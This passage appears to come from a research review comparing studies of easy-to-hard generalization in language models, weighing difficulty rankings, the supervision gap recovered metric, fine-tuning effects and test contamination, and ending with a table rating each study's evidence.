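Kordi and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving fell into the hardest group, and three large models all answered it incorrectly. A college question about classifying an enzyme fell into the easiest group of MMLU-Pro. Training data that people call easy may therefore include much that is hard for models, which would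 help it transfer.

That can be only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues also ranked problems by how well several models of about seven billion parameters did on them, and easy data still recovered most of the gap for Llama-2-70B. But they compared the easiest 30% of problems with the hardest 30%, while using ten groups allows a comparison of the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth. Hase and colleagues' third-grade result is also consistent with Kordi and colleagues' finding that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap grows, as are the tests on generated problems in OMEGA and DELTA.

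For scalable oversight, human difficulty is usually the relevant measure, because people can correctly answer problems they find easy, even those that are hard for models. If a training set of such problems transfers well because it spans many levels of difficulty for models, an overseer can still use it.

The studies also measured success differently. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the zero-shot score. Kordi and colleagues did not train and test on the same group, because the problems would have been identical, so their results have no direct equivalent of the Hard term in SGR. If hard training would have gained only one point, a gain of half a point gives an SGR of 0.5, even though it looks like failure when measured from the zero-shot score. On ARC, where no group of training problems helped much, SGR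 is close to undefined.

Easy examples are more likely to produce small gains when earlier training has already brought out most of what the model can do. Hase and colleagues used a base model for their main results, but Kordi and colleagues used models already trained extensively to follow instructions and answer questions. Another few hundred easy examples may have added little to that training.

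Further fine-tuning can also damage such a model. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model became significantly worse. They replaced those solutions with correct ones that the models had generated, which were closer to the models' usual style. Fine-tuning may have caused similar damage on other benchmarks, and this could explain some of the scores below zero-shot, rather than a failure to transfer. A limit of 256 tokens per response could also distort results on problems that need long solutions, because training can change the length of a model's responses.

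The MATH results of Kordi and colleagues do not directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues used only level-5 problems, as did the leaderboard that supplied their data, so even their easiest group belongs to what Sun and colleagues called hard.

Exposure to test problems could also widen the disagreement. Memorization can shrink the raw gains over zero-shot while still allowing a high SGR. Ranking problems by models' answers also moves widely memorized problems out of the hardest group, whereas human labels would keep them there.

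Neither study shows how large these effects were. Kordi and colleagues found almost the same ranking with only a quarter of the models (a correlation of at least 0.998), but a stable ranking can still reflect problems that most of the models had memorized.

Differences in baseline, starting model and width of the difficulty gap could explain much of the conflict between the published results, even without contamination. Researchers could test this by using one base model and one set of problems published after its training cutoff, and reporting both the plain gains and the supervision gap recovered (SGR) for human and model-based difficulty rankings.

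### Where each result stands

| Study | Claim | Controls relevant to exposure | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Easy data recovers 70–100% of the supervision gap | Shared base model; several model sizes and training methods; no clean test set | Fairly strong for ARC if exposure was limited; imprecise for MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8K |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning | Training on levels 1–3 comes close to training on all levels | MATH-500 kept out of training; separate overlap search for part of Llemma's data | Plausible, but the tests on hard problems are too small to exclude a moderate difference |
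| Sun and colleagues, reward models | Evaluators trained on easy problems help on hard ones | The same, with a second test in programming | Re-ranking results are promising but not tested on new problems; reinforcement learning gains were mostly on easy problems |
| Lightman and colleagues | Process reward models work on new questions | Exams published after pretraining data were compiled | Good evidence for reward models in general; no restriction to easy training |
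| Burns and colleagues, vision | A strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its data | No labels in the strong model's pretraining | Good evidence against leaked labels as a necessary cause; no test of easy-to-hard transfer |
| Kordi and colleagues | Transfer is weak across large gaps in difficulty | Comparisons across ten groups; no clean test set | Consistent across models, but not directly comparable with SGR; exposure could have reduced the measured gains |
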